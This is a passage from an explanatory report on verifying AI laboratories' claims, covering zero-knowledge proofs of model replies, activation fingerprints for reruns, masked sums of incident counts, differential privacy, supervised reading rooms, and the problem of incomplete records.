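Many proof systems do this by turning a computation into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* or less can have the same value at no more than *d* points. If the laboratory cheats anywhere in the computation, its polynomial will differ from the correct one, and a check at one point chosen at random from *N* will miss the difference with a probability of at most

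d / N

If *d* is about a billion (2^30) and *N* is 2^128, *d*/*N* is 2^−98, which is effectively zero. The laboratory must commit to its polynomial before it learns which point the check will use. Extra random terms prevent the value at that point from revealing anything about the secret data.

Charnock and colleagues cite two groups that applied such proofs to AI in 2024. South and colleagues proved how a hidden model had performed on a test, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extended the approach to audits of training data. For example, an outsider might ask whether a laboratory had trained a model on a benchmark's questions and get a provable yes or no.

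The main obstacle has been the amount of computing needed, since a proof used to take many orders of magnitude more than the model's reply. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its measured performance on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each *token* (a word or part of one).

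1. The provider commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
2. The user downloads the commitment, which is 6.5 megabytes, and sends a prompt.
3. The provider returns the reply with a proof. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 megabytes.
4. The user checks the proof in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

A single H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens a second, so 1,000 requests of about 1,000 tokens each would take it around two and a half hours. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

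That overhead would be practical for a short test but not for every customer. A laboratory could instead keep the necessary records and prove only the replies that an outsider later picked at random. If the outsider picked one reply in 1,000, an overhead of 72 times would fall to about 7%. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, 299 checks would give the outsider a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

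Users of FlashProve don't need to trust the provider or a chip manufacturer, but they need to trust the program that checks the proofs. The team therefore wrote a second, slower checker in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and proved that it accepts only the statements it should. The two checkers agreed on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

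The program that generates the proofs is not formally verified. A bug in it should not make a sound checker accept a false claim, but it might leak information about the weights, a risk that the laboratory bears.

The most useful feature for outside testing is that the tester and the customers could check replies against the same commitment, and so know that they were using the same model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify whether companies comply with rules on the pace of AI development. But FlashProve covers only a model's replies, and a rule about pace would probably concern training. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary treats proofs about training mainly as a direction for future research.

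### Rerunning a sample

Someone with the weights can check a model's replies with less computation by rerunning a sample of logged requests. But GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so even a faithful rerun may produce different words.

*TOPLOC*, a 2025 paper, deals with this by storing compact fingerprints of the model's activations that tolerate small differences. The fingerprints take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a request whose FlashProve proof would take up 19 megabytes. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

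The checker needs a copy of the weights, so the method works best for models that anyone can download. For a closed model, the rerun would have to happen inside an enclave or at an institution that the laboratory trusted with the weights.

### Totals without the individual figures

Other questions concern the whole industry. Suppose a regulator wants to know how many serious incidents three companies had in total last quarter, and none of them will reveal its own number, even to the regulator. Company A had 40, B had 25 and C had 35.

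Each pair of companies privately draws a random number between 0 and 999, called a mask. One adds the mask to its figure, and the other subtracts it. A and B draw 310, A and C draw 120, and B and C draw 75. The arithmetic wraps round at 1,000, as a clock does at 12, so −210 becomes 790.

| Company | Calculation | Figure it announces |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 + 310 + 120 = 470 | 470 |
| B | 25 − 310 + 75 = −210 | 790 |
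| C | 35 − 120 − 75 = −160 | 840 |

The announced figures add up to 2,100, which wraps round to 100, the true total, because each mask was added once and subtracted once. No one can learn B's figure from its announcement of 790 alone, since its masks made every number from 0 to 999 equally likely. The method takes almost no computation, but if a company drops out after drawing its masks, the others have to start again or have a way to remove those masks.

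This method is a simple case of *secure multi-party computation*, in which several parties calculate a result from data they keep secret from one another. It can't protect a figure that the result gives away. If only A and B took part, the total would be 65, and A could subtract its own 40 to learn that B had 25. B could learn A's figure the same way. With three companies, A learns only that the other two had 60 incidents between them, but A and B could pool their numbers and work out that C had 35.

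Few companies build frontier models, so this is a serious limit. Changes in membership can also expose a company. If C left the scheme and the other two had about the same number of incidents the next quarter, the fall in the total would roughly reveal C's earlier figure.

### Adding noise

One way to protect companies from such subtraction is to add random error to the published result. *Differential privacy*, a formal version of this method, limits how much one participant's data can change the probability of any published result, to a factor of at most e^ε. A common setting is ε = 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7. A smaller ε gives more privacy but a less accurate answer.

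Suppose five companies each estimate the share of their research that AI does, as a number between 0 and 1, and want to publish the average. One company could change the average by at most 1/5, or 0.2, by moving from one extreme to the other. The standard method draws the error from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a spread that depends on this maximum change:

scale = 0.2 / ε = 0.2

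standard deviation = √2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.28

If the true average were 0.5, the published figure could easily be 0.3 or 0.7, and about a quarter of the time the error would exceed 0.28. A forecaster who saw the figure rise from 0.4 to 0.6 would have little idea whether the true average had changed. To reduce the typical error to 0.03, the companies would need an ε of about 9.4. At that level, a change in one company's data could alter the probability of a given result by a factor of more than 12,000, so the guarantee provides almost no privacy. Publishing every quarter weakens privacy further, because four releases at ε = 1 can reveal as much as one release at ε = 4.

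Adding noise to protect individual answers distorts an average much less when the group is large. If each of the 1,334 staff in Anthropic's August survey had given a number between 0 and 1, the same setting would protect every answer with a typical error of about 0.001. A laboratory could therefore publish accurate averages from a big staff survey without exposing any employee's answer. With only five companies, the noise needed to hide each company's figure from the others would make the average useless.

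### Reading rooms, laptops and visits

Companies in other industries have long shown secrets to outsiders with simpler precautions. In American patent cases, for instance, the other side's expert often reads a company's source code in a locked room, on a computer with no internet connection, and can print only a limited number of pages.

| Arrangement | What the outsider does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
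|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | Reads documents on the company's premises and takes no copies | May notice something nobody thought to ask about | Can't run new analyses, and will remember some secrets |
| Company laptop | Searches and analyses records through a temporary, logged account | Can follow a question through the records for weeks | The company can see every search and decides what the account can reach |
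| Supervised visit | Watches staff run an analysis and questions them | Can ask follow-up questions immediately | Visits are short, and staff can prepare what they show |

Charnock and colleagues list further precautions from other industries, such as screening and escorting visitors, automatically disabling their accounts, and banning wireless connections on their personal devices. These measures require staff time but no new technology, and they work for models of any size. Laboratories already use some of them with embedded evaluators.

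When someone reads a company's documents in a reading room, other people have to trust that person's report of what they contained. Anyone can verify a proof from FlashProve by running the checker. The company also has to trust readers not to pass on what they remember, perhaps to a future employer.

Reading has also failed in a way that fingerprints might have prevented. From 2010, a centre in Banbury, England, examined the source code of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei for the British government. Huawei paid for the centre, whose staff had security clearances. Even so, the centre's oversight board warned in 2019 that nobody could be sure the code the staff had read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's build process did not let them reproduce the finished product. An evaluator who reads training records in a laboratory's office would face the same doubt unless the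 laboratory had committed to those records as it made them.

### Incomplete data and the wrong question

All of these methods depend on the company supplying accurate and complete data. If staff left half the incidents out of a log, an enclave would count the entries correctly but miss the omitted incidents. In the example of the three companies, A could enter 10 instead of 40. The published total would then be 70 instead of 100, and only A could work out the true total.

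Evidence outside a company's control can expose some lies. The workshop summary describes sensors that measure a data centre's power use. Their readings are noisy and coarse, but they could reveal that a company has misreported its computing power. Sensors cannot detect an entry missing from an incident log. For that, a regulator needs employees who are free to speak, penalties for false statements, or a victim's report to compare with the log.

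Correct arithmetic on complete data can still give a misleading result. A zero-knowledge proof could have shown that Anthropic correctly added up the answers to its 15-person staff survey, even though the total counted a missing response as a negative one. A researcher who had only a mock version of the survey might never have seen a blank answer, and so would not have written a program to look for one.

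The technical methods also require someone to state the question in advance. Before Google disclosed that it had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, an outsider would have had little reason to use an enclave to check whether the grader had access to that reasoning. Someone reading the training records might have found the mistake by chance. A laboratory could therefore let a few people read widely in the records first, then turn what they find into a computation that an enclave repeats on every later training run, without anyone reading the records again.
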